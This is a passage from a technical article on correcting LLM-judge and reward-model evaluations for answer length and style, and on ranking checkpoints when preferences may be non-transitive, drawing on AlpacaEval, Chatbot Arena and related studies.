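For example, a model might have a strength difference of −0.4 and a φ of 0.8. Ignoring the instruction term, its log-odds of winning are −0.4 + 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.21 (a 55% win probability) when its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and −0.4 (40%) when the answers are equally long. The judge would usually prefer this model's long answers, but the correction ranks the model below the baseline.

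The corrected figure keeps the symmetry of an ordinary win rate, because swapping the two models changes the sign of every term.

Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulty of the instructions once, using all the models on the leaderboard. They then fit the remaining coefficients separately for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change the old scores. A team tracking checkpoints also needs its old scores to stay the same when it adds a new checkpoint.

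### Cutting answers short

Someone could exploit this correction by cutting all of a model's answers to a few characters, except those that clearly beat the baseline at a similar length. The model would then lose whenever its answer is short and win whenever the lengths match. The regression would attribute the losses to length, so the estimate for equal lengths would be very favourable to the model.

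Dubois and colleagues tried this by cutting GPT-4's answers short. The cut answers had a raw win rate of 3.7% but a corrected win rate of 25.9%. To limit the effect, they added a small penalty on large values of φ, known as regularisation. With the penalty, the fit attributes poor results to the model's strength first and uses length to explain only what remains. This lowered the corrected win rate to 12.2% and hardly changed the results of models whose answers hadn't been manipulated.

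The cut answers still gained 8.5 points from the correction. But the trick wouldn't have helped, because every version of GPT-4 near the top of the leaderboard had a corrected win rate of at least 30% with its full answers. For a development team, answers cut off by accident are a greater danger. If a checkpoint often stops in the middle of an answer, a length correction will offset part of the resulting drop in its win rate. The team should count unfinished answers separately before applying any correction.

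### Does the correction work?

The corrected win rate of GPT-4 Turbo ranged only from 41.9% with the concise prompt to 51.6% with the detailed one. The benefit varied by model. The last two columns of this table convert each range into log-odds, which makes strong and weak models comparable.

| Model | Raw win rate, concise to detailed | Corrected win rate, concise to detailed | Raw range in log-odds | Corrected range in log-odds |
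|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (1106) | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.9% to 51.6% | 1.80 | 0.39 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% to 24.6% | 23.0% to 23.2% | 0.72 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4 (0613) | 9.4% to 23.2% | 21.6% to 33.8% | 1.07 | 0.62 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | 18.2% to 30.3% | 1.16 | 0.67 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (1106) | 7.4% to 12.8% | 15.8% to 22.0% | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0% to 2.9% | 4.5% to 6.8% | 0.38 | 0.44 |

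The correction removed nearly the whole effect for Mixtral and over three quarters of it for GPT-4 Turbo, but only about 42% for the older GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. Some of the remaining effect may reflect a real difference in quality, because a model told to be concise can leave out things readers need.

The ranking's Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena's also rose from 0.94 to 0.98, with a p-value of 0.07, which is suggestive rather than conclusive. GPT-4 (0613), whose answers were on average just over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places. Several preference-trained open models that wrote more than the baseline fell 8 places.

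Arena's ranking did not yet correct for length, and its voters also like long answers. The higher correlation therefore shows that AlpacaEval's judge favoured length more than the voters did, and that the correction removed some of this excess. It doesn't show that equal length is the right standard.

Dubois and colleagues compared their method with two simpler ones. The length-balanced win rate is the average of the win rate on instructions where the tested model wrote more than the baseline and the win rate on those where it wrote less. The length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average length difference. In the table, sensitivity to prompting is the normalised standard deviation of the win rate across the concise, ordinary and detailed prompts.

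| Method | Correlation with Arena | Sensitivity to prompting | Points gained by cutting answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

The length-balanced version is easy to calculate, but it can depend on very few prompts. If B's answer is shorter than A's on only 12 of 500 prompts, those 12 prompts determine half of the result.

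### Arena's style control

In July 2024, OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini ranked near the top of Chatbot Arena, well above where many people expected. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* examined battles between GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that GPT-4o-mini had a distinctive style, with many lists and line breaks. The article also found that Claude refused slightly too many requests, so style was not the only possible reason for the high ranking.

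LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, responded with style control. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds four features to the Bradley-Terry fit: the length of each answer in tokens and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Each feature enters as

(value for A − value for B) / (value for A + value for B),

rescaled so that the features' coefficients are comparable. Dividing by the sum turns an absolute difference into a relative one. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 on this scale, and answers of 20 and 40 tokens by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases.

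The fit then estimates the models' scores and the style coefficients together:

log-odds that A wins = score(A) − score(B) + γ₁ × length + γ₂ × lists + γ₃ × headers + γ₄ × bold.

When the fit included all four features, the coefficients were 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If two models are equally strong, an answer that is one standard deviation higher in relative length has a 56% chance of winning, equivalent to a lead of about 43 Arena points. The same difference in lists is equivalent to about 5 points.

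Length and formatting are correlated because long answers tend to contain more lists. When LMSYS left length out of the fit, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. The small formatting coefficients therefore show only that formatting adds little to the prediction once the fit includes length, and voters may still respond to formatting.

Style control changed the ranking considerably. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The top three models overall kept their places. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 2nd to a tie for 1st.

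Arena's *Sentiment Control*, from April 2025, also corrected for the number of emojis and the tone of the answers. A language model classified tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. After this correction, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7 rose.

Huang and colleagues report that style control has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025. In August 2025, however, Arena returned its ranking of search-based models to the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, because style affected votes differently there. A correction estimated on chat answers may therefore not suit answers with citations and search results.

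### New coefficients from RSI Arena

Huang and colleagues applied the same method to their own votes. They held two rounds, the second after the agents had trained their models further with feedback from the first. Excluding battles with web search left 795 votes from the first round and 1,096 from the second. The table gives the coefficients, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Feature | Arena, 2024 | First round | Second round |
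|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.25 | 0.17 (−0.04 to 0.37) | 0.39 (0.24 to 0.56) |
| List items | 0.03 | 0.29 (0.12 to 0.49) | 0.22 (0.07 to 0.37) |
| Headers | 0.02 | −0.01 (−0.19 to 0.17) | 0.12 (−0.02 to 0.25) |
| Bold passages | 0.02 | 0.22 (0.03 to 0.45) | −0.01 (−0.16 to 0.16) |

Arena's value for length lies within both intervals, so there is no clear evidence that the effect of length has changed. Lists mattered much more than in Arena's data, and bold text mattered only in the first round. Because there are so few votes and the features overlap, the fit can't reliably separate the effects of length, lists and bold text, so the sum of their effects is more trustworthy than any single coefficient.

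The correction still made a large difference to the ratings, which use Arena's point scale. In the first round, the reference model that NVIDIA trained from the same base scored 1,182 without style control, and the best agent-trained model, built by GPT-6 Astra, scored 1,161. With style control, they were almost level at 1,094 and 1,095. The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose median answer was only 61 tokens, rose from 796 to 887 but stayed last.

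Length and style coefficients estimated on another website or in another year are a poor basis for correcting a team's own results, because the team's judge, prompts and checkpoints are different. The team usually has enough comparisons to estimate the coefficients itself.

### Correcting reward model scores

Dubois and colleagues suggest that their correction could also be useful in RLHF but leave this to future work. For comparing checkpoints, the adaptation is simple. A reward model gives a numerical difference on each prompt instead of a verdict, so an ordinary linear regression can replace the logistic one:

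dᵢ = α + λ × ln(length of A's answer / length of B's answer) + error.

Here dᵢ is the paired difference on prompt i, in which prompt offsets cancel, and λ measures how much the score difference grows with relative length. The logarithm is zero when the answers are equally long, so α is the estimated mean difference at equal length.

Suppose A leads by 0.40 on average and the average logarithm of the length ratio is 0.5, so A's answers are typically 1.65 times as long. If λ is 0.6, length accounts for 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 of the lead, which leaves α = 0.10. The team can also add differences in lists or headers to the regression. To get a confidence interval, it can repeat the whole regression on each bootstrap resample.

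The logarithm is close to Arena's measure. For answers of lengths a and b,

(a − b) / (a + b) = tanh(½ × ln(a / b)),

so for moderate differences Arena's feature is about half the logarithm of the ratio, and for extreme ones it levels off. The logarithm has a practical advantage, because the team can also correct each answer separately:

corrected score = r(x, y) − λ × ln(length of y).

Subtracting two corrected scores for the same prompt gives the corrected paired difference. The team can estimate λ once and use it to score later checkpoints without comparing every pair. If it estimated a new λ for each checkpoint, the corrected scores would no longer be comparable.

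Statistical software often standardises a variable by subtracting its mean as well as dividing by its standard deviation. It is easy to do this to the length ratios by mistake. Zero then represents the average length difference between A and B instead of equal length, and α equals the uncorrected lead of 0.40.

The other mistake is to trust a prediction far outside the data. If A's answer is at least 1.5 times as long as B's on every prompt, the data contain no comparisons at equal length, and the estimate depends entirely on the assumption that the linear trend continues to equal length. The same applies to the logistic regressions for win rates. Sampling several answers to each prompt from both checkpoints helps, because a checkpoint's answers vary in length and usually include some that are close in length to the other checkpoint's.

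A team may also want to remove only part of λ. If careful human raters also reward length, but half as strongly as the reward model, subtracting the whole effect would make the scores agree less with those raters. The team can convert the human ratings to the reward model's scale, fit the same kind of regression to both sets of judgements, and subtract only the difference between the two length effects.

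### Distracting features in pairs and single grades

The regressions can only correct for features that someone has measured. *Pairwise or Pointwise* examines whether the format of the judgement makes a difference. It tests three distracting features: an assertive tone, wordy and complex language, and flattery. The judges were four open-weight language models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

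In the main experiment, each judge first chose between two existing answers to questions from MT-Bench, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations. OpenAI's o3-mini then rewrote the losing answer to add one of the features, with instructions to leave facts, numbers and any errors unchanged. The judge compared the answers again, and the researchers counted how often the former loser now won. In these pairwise comparisons, the judge saw the answers in both orders, to balance position bias. In the other format, the judge graded each answer alone from 1 to 7, and the researchers compared the grades.

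| Feature added to the losing answer | Verdicts reversed, pairwise | Verdicts reversed, single grades |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive tone | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| Wordy, complex language | 35.2% | 9.25% |
| Flattery | 34.9% | 9.7% |

All four judges had higher average reversal rates for pairs (32% to 38%) than for single grades (9% to 10%).

A second dataset contained 400 prompts, each with three formatting rules that a program could check, such as a fixed number of paragraphs. The judges had instructions to consider only these rules and ignore length. When both answers followed all the rules, judges grading each answer separately gave them the same grade in 85% to 93% of cases, but judges comparing the two called a tie in only 2% to 7%. In these comparisons, they usually preferred the answer with the distracting feature. Telling a judge to ignore length is therefore not enough to correct for it.

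The researchers also took an answer that broke some of the rules and made it sound more assertive. Pairwise accuracy dropped sharply when the answer broke one or two rules, while single grades stayed about as accurate as before.

Some of the reversals may be justified, because a rewrite by a capable model may make an answer clearer despite the instructions. Single grades change less often partly because they are coarse. A judge that gives both answers a 6 can't be distracted into preferring one, but it also misses small real differences, which are often most of what separates neighbouring checkpoints. Broken formatting rules, by contrast, are large differences and easy to check.

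The advantage of single grades may not carry over to reward models, which the experiment did not include. A reward model scores answers one at a time, but it is usually trained on pairwise choices, so it may reproduce the annotators' response to an assertive tone or extra words. A team can test this by having a language model rewrite some stored answers without adding content, and measuring how much their scores change. Unlike the regression, this test changes the style while keeping the content the same.

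### When length carries value

The main objection to all these corrections is that longer answers are often better. B's letter to the landlord may be longer because it includes the deadline for the repair. A correction that treats the benefit of including that deadline as an effect of length makes B look worse than it is.

A model that explains its reasoning step by step writes a longer answer and is also more likely to be right. The fit contains no measure of correctness, so it attributes part of the benefit of being right to length. LMSYS acknowledges this problem.

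The same can happen with other features. Scale AI controls for loading time and found that users preferred answers that took longer to load. Users may have associated the wait with more careful thought. But models that reason before answering are slower, and on difficult prompts they did better than the same models without reasoning. Controlling for loading time alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from 2nd place to 7th, and may have removed some of the credit it had earned for better answers. Tone can also be part of the task. In Arena's data, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some visitors had asked the model to make fun of them.

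Dubois and colleagues use terms from causal analysis to explain what their correction measures. Replacing A with B can change a verdict directly, through what the answers contain at a given length, or indirectly, because B writes more and the judge favors longer answers. Statisticians call the second a mediated effect. The raw win rate includes both effects. The length-controlled win rate is meant to isolate the direct effect by estimating what the judge would have preferred if the lengths had been the same.

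On this view, a corrected win rate shows whether B is better for reasons other than length, and isn't a purer measure of overall quality. This matters because length is easy to change. If B leads only because its answers are longer, the team could get much the same result without further training by asking for longer answers in A's system prompt.

To isolate the direct effect of length on the verdict, the regression needs to account for anything that affects both. Completeness affects both, and neither AlpacaEval nor Arena measures it. The estimated effect of length therefore probably includes some of the value of complete answers, and setting that effect to zero removes that value too.

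RSI Arena shows how hard it can be to separate better answers from longer ones. Between the two rounds, the median answer of the model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash grew from 61 to 508 tokens, and its rating relative to NVIDIA's model improved by 172 points even with style control. Many of the original answers were too short to be useful, so the extra text may have been a real improvement that a length correction shouldn't remove. Alternatively, the correction may have been too weak for such a large change. On 12 benchmarks, the model's median progress from the base model's score to that of NVIDIA's version rose by only 4 percentage points, but benchmarks don't reward a full explanation. Another agent's model gained 98 points with almost no change in length.

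In the second round, Astra's model and NVIDIA's were again about level with style control. But in a final set of 65 direct battles between them, some with web search, voters preferred NVIDIA's model 39 times and Astra's 18 times. The raw result is better for predicting which model these voters would choose, while the corrected result is more useful for judging whether a training run improved the content of the answers.

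If the raw and length-corrected results favour the same checkpoint, the team doesn't need to decide how much of the length effect reflects real value. If they disagree, the team can calculate how much would have to for the raw leader to stay ahead. Suppose B leads by 0.20 in log-odds and the regression attributes 0.35 to length, so that B trails by 0.15 after the correction. B is still ahead if more than 0.15 / 0.35, or about 43%, of the length effect reflects real value. Annotators can then read a sample of B's longer answers and mark which additions a user would need. In the landlord letter, they would mark a repair deadline but not a second paragraph of pleasantries.

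The team can also equalise the lengths by adjusting A's system prompt until A's answers are about as long as B's, then generating new answers to the same prompts and comparing the two checkpoints again. The judge then compares real answers of similar length, so the team doesn't need a regression to predict the verdicts. However, the adjusted system prompt may change more than length.

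## Ranking several checkpoints when preferences may not be transitive

A team with more than two candidate checkpoints needs a ranking, or at least a winner. Sorting checkpoints by mean reward always gives a ranking, but pairwise win rates may not, because A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. Preferences that never form such a cycle are transitive.

### A cycle from consistent scores

Suppose a reward model scores the answers of three checkpoints to three prompts as follows.

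| Prompt | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to a landlord | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Weekend in Lisbon | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Poem for a retiring colleague | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Mean | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A scores higher than B on the letter and the poem, B scores higher than C on the letter and the weekend, and C scores higher than A on the weekend and the poem. Each checkpoint therefore has a 67% win rate against one rival and a 33% win rate against the other. The scores rank the three answers to every prompt in a clear order. The cycle comes from counting wins across prompts on which different checkpoints do best. Political scientists call this the Condorcet paradox, in which every voter has a consistent ranking but the majority's preferences form a cycle.

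Averaging Bradley-Terry probabilities instead of counting wins doesn't remove the cycle. A leads B by 1 on two prompts and trails by 2 on the other, which gives A an average win probability of 52.7%. B has the same advantage over C, and C over A. Mean rewards can't form a cycle. Here they produce a three-way tie, but raising the score of C's poem slightly, to 3.3, would give C the highest mean, although B would still beat it on two of the three prompts.

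A team that used one of these checkpoints as a fixed baseline would never notice the cycle. It would get a clear ranking that depends entirely on the baseline:

| Baseline | Win rates against the baseline | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A | C 67%, A 50%, B 33% | C, A, B |
| B | A 67%, B 50%, C 33% | A, B, C |
| C | B 67%, C 50%, A 33% | B, C, A |

An LLM judge can also produce a cycle on a single prompt. It might choose A's response over B's for its tone, B's over C's for its completeness, and C's over A's for its brevity. A reward model can't do this, because no three numbers satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). To find the cause of a cycle, a team has to examine the verdicts prompt by prompt. If the verdicts are consistent on each prompt, the cycle comes from the checkpoints' different strengths, and a better judge won't remove it.

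Chance can also produce cycles. Suppose three checkpoints are equally good and the team compares each pair on a separate set of prompts. Each of the three results can go either way, and two of the eight combinations are cycles, so the team will see a cycle 25% of the time. If it uses the same prompts for all pairs and the judge ranks the three answers to each prompt consistently, this falls to about 9%. The win rates behind a cycle among close checkpoints therefore need error bars, like any other result.

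### Contradictory verdicts from LLM judges

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often an LLM judge's verdicts on a single instruction were inconsistent with any ranking. They used AlpacaEval's 805 instructions and saved answers from 20 chat models, with GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo as judges. Each judge compared every pair of answers twice in each order. The researchers averaged the four preference probabilities and treated averages between 47.5% and 52.5% as ties.

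Three verdicts counted as non-transitive if no ranking, even one with ties, could produce them. This includes full cycles and milder conflicts, such as A beating B and B beating C while A and C tie. The table gives the share of instructions with non-transitive verdicts for four groups of models. In the columns marked "no tie band", any average above 50% counts as a win, so nearly all the non-transitive cases there are full cycles.

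| Models compared | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo, no tie band | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo, no tie band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5 72B, Mistral 7B | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5 72B, Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Yi 34B, Qwen1.5 72B, Mistral 7B | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| Qwen1.5 72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 (0314) | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

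GPT-4 Turbo's judgments contradicted each other most often in the last group, whose three models were about equally good. Most of the contradictions involved near-ties. Full cycles occurred on 2 to 23 of the 805 instructions.

Position bias explains most of these cases. In the last group, GPT-4 Turbo gave non-transitive verdicts on 68 instructions. On 67 of them, at least one of its three preferences changed when the answers swapped places. Only one of the 217 instructions where all three preferences stayed the same had a non-transitive verdict. Xu and colleagues argue that the judge also applies shifting criteria to answers of similar quality, but these counts suggest that this explains few of the cases in this group. For GPT-4 Turbo, judging both orders instead of picking one at random reduced non-transitive cases by 17% to 44%.

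GPT-3.5 Turbo had a much stronger position bias. On more than 96% of the instructions, at least one of its preferences depended on the order of the responses. Averaging the two orders left many probabilities close to 50%, so they fell within the tie band and counted as ties, which often conflicted with the remaining verdicts.

The judge's low rate of full cycles doesn't show that it judges well, because a judge that always chose the longer answer would also be perfectly transitive. Xu and colleagues suspect that other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers, determined the verdicts that remained after averaging.

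Changing the judge's instructions did little to reduce non-transitivity. In the last group, a checklist of points to consider reduced GPT-4 Turbo's non-transitive cases from 68 to 64. Asking the judge to write out its reasoning first made its verdicts less dependent on the order of the responses but raised the number of non-transitive cases to 153. Allowing the judge to declare ties didn't solve the problem either.

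*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a far higher figure, 67.96% for the judge Qwen2.5-Max, but uses a different measure. For each question, it draws an arrow from the losing answer to the winning one in every pair, or arrows in both directions if the verdict depends on the order of the answers. It then counts the answers in any group where following the arrows can lead from any member to any other, leaving out groups that consist only of ties. When a question has many answers, a few order-dependent verdicts can put most of them into one such group.

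Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned smaller judges on Qwen2.5-Max's verdicts. Removing the verdicts that conflicted with a reconstructed ranking lowered non-transitivity from 64.28% to 50.50%, but agreement with human raters rose by only 0.6%. A team that selects a judge for its consistency may therefore gain little accuracy.

### Whole models and the choice of baseline

Contradictions on single instructions largely cancel out over 805 instructions. Xu and colleagues found no cycle among the 20 models when GPT-4 Turbo judged each pair of responses in both orders. When they kept only one randomly chosen judgment for each comparison, a cycle appeared in which Qwen1.5-72B-Chat beat Yi-34B-Chat, Yi-34B-Chat beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B-Chat.

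Even without cycles, the win rates didn't quite follow the Bradley-Terry rule that odds multiply along a chain. GPT-4 Turbo won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, which won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. The rule implies that GPT-4 Turbo should also win 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. A consistent judge could still produce this result, because win rates averaged over many prompts can depart from the rule even if the preferences on each prompt follow it.

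Xu and colleagues then made 20 rankings, using each model in turn as the baseline. Only 20% of the models had the same rank in all of them. On average, two rankings gave 61% of the models the same position.

This test is strict, because two neighbours that swap places count as two changes, and some models were very close. On AlpacaEval's own leaderboard, for example, Qwen1.5-72B-Chat had a win rate of 26.5% and Claude 3 Sonnet 25.6%. Very strong or very weak baselines also make close models harder to separate. The result is a good reason not to rank close checkpoints against a single baseline, but it isn't evidence of widespread cycles.

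### Round-robin and Swiss-style tournaments

In a round-robin tournament, the judge compares every pair of models on the same instructions, and a Bradley-Terry fit turns the results into one score per model. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so AlpacaEval's 805 instructions require 152,950 comparisons, and the judge should see each one in both orders. Xu and colleagues used the judge's averaged probabilities in the fit instead of win counts, which matched human votes slightly better.

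They compared the resulting rankings with Arena's style-controlled ranking from September 2024. In the table, the Kendall correlation is the share of model pairs that appear in the same order in two rankings minus the share that appear in opposite orders. The last column is calculated from this correlation.

| Method | Spearman correlation | Kendall correlation | Pairs ordered differently from Arena |
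|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, one baseline | 81.4% | 63.2% | 35 of 190 |
| Round-robin | 85.4% | 68.4% | 30 of 190 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 95.0% | 82.1% | 17 of 190 |
| Round-robin, length-controlled | 96.4% | 86.3% | 13 of 190 |

The round-robin put four or five more pairs of models in the same order as Arena, while length control did this for 17 or 18. A team with a limited budget should therefore correct for length before paying for a full tournament. With only 20 models, a gain of four pairs could be partly luck.

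A tournament averages results over many opponents, but it can't turn a cycle into a true ranking. The Bradley-Terry fit gives the three checkpoints in the opening example equal scores, so it predicts a 50% win rate for every pair, even though one checkpoint in each pair wins 67% of the time.

The result also depends on which models are included. Suppose the team adds a near-copy of B, saved a few training steps later. A now has two opponents that it beats and C has two that it loses to, so A's average win rate rises to 56% and C's falls to 44%, even though neither checkpoint has changed. Including ten neighbouring checkpoints from one training run would likewise give their shared strengths and weaknesses too much influence on the other models' scores.

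To reduce the cost, Xu and colleagues propose a method called Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking (SWIM), modelled on Swiss-system tournaments. It adds models to a ranking one at a time:

1. The new model meets a randomly chosen model that already has a rank.
2. A Bradley-Terry fit gives the new model a provisional score.
3. The new model meets the opponent with the closest score that it hasn't yet faced, and the fit is repeated.
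4. Step 3 continues until the number of opponents reaches the base-2 logarithm of the size of the ranked pool, rounded up.

When 16 models are already ranked, SWIM compares a new model with four of them instead of all 16. In repeated trials with random selections of models, SWIM agreed with Arena almost as well as the full round-robin did. It needs fewer comparisons because it skips match-ups between models of very different strength, whose results are easy to predict. But every new model changes the fit, so the scores of older checkpoints can shift.

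### Fixed anchor opponents

A team that wants stable scores can compare every new checkpoint with the same set of opponents, called anchors. *JP-TL-Bench*, a benchmark for translation between Japanese and English, works this way. Lin and Lensenmayer (2026) built it at Shisa.AI, which develops bilingual models, because standard translation metrics no longer separated the company's better systems.

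The benchmark has 70 texts and 20 anchor models with stored translations. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compares the candidate's translation of each text with all 20 anchor translations, which makes 1,400 judgments. Evaluating a candidate costs about $7 and typically takes 10 to 30 minutes. The software then fits a Bradley-Terry model to these judgments and the stored judgments between the anchors. It never includes two candidates in the same fit, so testing another candidate can't change an earlier one's score.

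Lin and Lensenmayer picked the anchors from nearly 200 models so that the anchors' win rates were spread roughly evenly from about 2% to 96%. Any candidate in that range meets some opponents close to its own strength, which a single baseline can't guarantee. Because all candidates face the same anchors equally often, the fit mostly converts their total wins to a more convenient scale.

The scores are comparable only while the anchors, the judge and the fitting code stay the same. Lin and Lensenmayer therefore number their anchor sets like software releases, and scores from different major versions are not comparable. The choice of anchors can also bias scores towards particular styles. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is also the second-strongest anchor, so any preference it has for its own style would make that anchor harder to beat. The benchmark covers only translation, and anchors for general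 chat would need a wider range of prompts and model families.

Anchors, like a single baseline, are more useful during a long training run than for the final choice between two or three candidates, which should be made by comparing them directly.

### Related models on Arena

Human votes depart from the Bradley-Terry model in a way that directly concerns developers. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, a preprint from November 2026, analysed 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. They sorted pairs of models by how closely they were related and extended the usual formula with a multiplier k:

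log-odds that i beats j = k × (score(i) − score(j)).

For unrelated models, k is 1. A larger k means that votes are more one-sided, or more decisive, than the models' scores imply.

| Relation | Example | k | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | GPT-4 from March and June 2023 | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 |
| Sizes within one generation | Llama 3 8B and 70B | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 |
| Other models from one laboratory | – | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 |

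With a k of 1.37, a predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and 70% becomes 76%. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against shared opponents imply 60.3%. The gap can be larger for two versions of one model. Yi-large-preview won 65% of its 229 decisive votes against Yi-large, although their scores imply 55%.

One explanation from research on choice is that a difference matters more when the options are otherwise similar. Two versions of a model may write almost the same letter to the landlord, except that one gets a date wrong. Voters see few other differences, so they vote based on the mistake. When they compare the letter containing the mistake with one from an unrelated model, they also weigh differences in tone, length and structure.

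Each model's appeal in a vote can be modeled as its score plus a random part. The random parts of related models tend to be correlated, and whatever they share cancels when voters compare the two models. If the correlation is ρ for related models and zero for unrelated ones, the multiplier k is approximately 1 / √(1 − ρ), so a multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47.

Votes became more decisive as the answers became more alike in wording and formatting. Similarity of meaning predicted decisiveness less well. The data don't establish the cause, because voters may also differ in how much they value qualities that related models share, which could produce the same pattern.

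### Ties and newer votes

Related models also tie more often. Voters called a tie in 44% of votes between versions of one model and 35% of votes between unrelated models. The multipliers above leave ties out, and other treatments give smaller values for versions:

| Treatment of ties | Versions | Sizes | Same laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties dropped | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| Ties modelled as a separate result | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
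| Ties counted as half a win | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |

The two effects partly offset each other in an ordinary win rate. Suppose a new version's score implies it should win 60% of decisive votes. If 35% of votes are ties, each counted as half a win, its overall win rate would be 56.5%. Multiplying the log-odds by 1.37 raises its share of decisive votes to 63.5%, but if ties also rise to 44%, its overall win rate is only 57.6%.

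Bakshi and colleagues repeated the analysis on 135,634 votes from April to July 2025, covering 53 newer models. The multipliers were 1.24 for versions, 1.15 for sizes and 1.17 for other models from the same laboratory. Together they differ significantly from 1, but with a higher minimum number of votes per pair, the interval for each relation reaches or nearly reaches 1. The newer data therefore support the effect but do not show that it is as large as before.

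The original result also held in several other checks. Arena shows new models more often, but that didn't cause the result, because leaving out each model's first four weeks raised the multiplier for versions to 1.64. Unrelated models launched within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99. But the estimate for versions is based on only 17 pairs of models, so a few unusual releases could change it a lot.

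Near-copies also distort results when a judge sees more than two answers at once, a problem that comparing answers in pairs avoids. To save comparisons, a team might show a judge answers from three checkpoints and count first choices. Bakshi and colleagues tested such three-way choices with four LLM judges and answers from eight models to 200 prompts. They compared adding a near-copy of one model with adding an unrelated model of similar strength. The near-copy took more votes from the model it resembled, which raised the third model's odds against that model by about 10%. Within single prompts, the increase averaged only about 3% and could have been due to chance.

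### Inferring a new version's lead from a leaderboard

Suppose an Arena leaderboard puts a new version 50 points ahead of the old one. The usual conversion gives the new version a win probability of 57.1%. Multiplying the gap by 1.19, to match Arena's practice of counting ties as half a win, gives 58.5%. The leaderboard order is still right, but the gap looks slightly too small, whichever version is ahead.

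A developer shouldn't apply the multiplier mechanically. Bakshi and colleagues set their correction using older votes and tested it on later ones, but couldn't establish that it improved predictions of which related model would win. In two sets of later votes, the best-fitting multiplier was only 1.10 or 1.11, which changes a typical predicted win rate between related models by about one percentage point, often less than the sampling error in the scores.

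Direct votes between the two versions need no correction. Bakshi and colleagues simulated how accurately a developer could estimate a new version's win rate against the old one when votes went to direct comparisons and when they were spread over other opponents, as on Arena. The table gives the typical error in percentage points.

| Decisive votes | Other opponents, ordinary scores | Other opponents, corrected scores | Direct comparison |
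|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.8 | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| 300 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 3,000 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

Unless the developer knows the right multiplier, votes against other opponents leave an error of about 2.5 points, however many it collects. The simulation assumes that all other models' scores are known exactly and, in the third column, that the developer knows the multiplier, so real results would be less accurate. Reducing the error to 3 points with direct votes takes about 260 decisive votes, or about 460 votes in total if 44% are ties.

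On Arena, an unreleased model can meet its released predecessor, but a developer has to compare two unreleased checkpoints elsewhere.

### How much cycles matter when choosing a winner

Arena's text votes show little sign of cycles. Bakshi and colleagues compared unrelated models' direct results with those implied by shared opponents and found almost perfect agreement, with a slope of 0.99 where the Bradley-Terry model predicts 1. They also fitted more flexible statistical models that can represent cycles, but these predicted new votes hardly any better than ordinary scores and did worse for pairs of chat models that were missing from the training data. Correcting for related models barely changed the 2024 ranking and moved no model's score by more than 8 points.

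Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, tested ordering assumptions on four sets of Arena results, limited to models with public prices. The strictest condition they tested for groups of three models is strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if A beats B and B beats C, A's win rate against C is at least as high as both A's win rate against B and B's win rate against C. Any set of Bradley-Terry scores satisfies this condition.

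| Arena results | Strong stochastic transitivity | Free of cycles | One model beats all others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text chat | no | yes | yes |
| Search | no | yes | yes |
| Questions about images | no | no | yes |
| Image generation | no | no | yes |

On questions about images, Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. An experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro beat every other model in the set, including these three.

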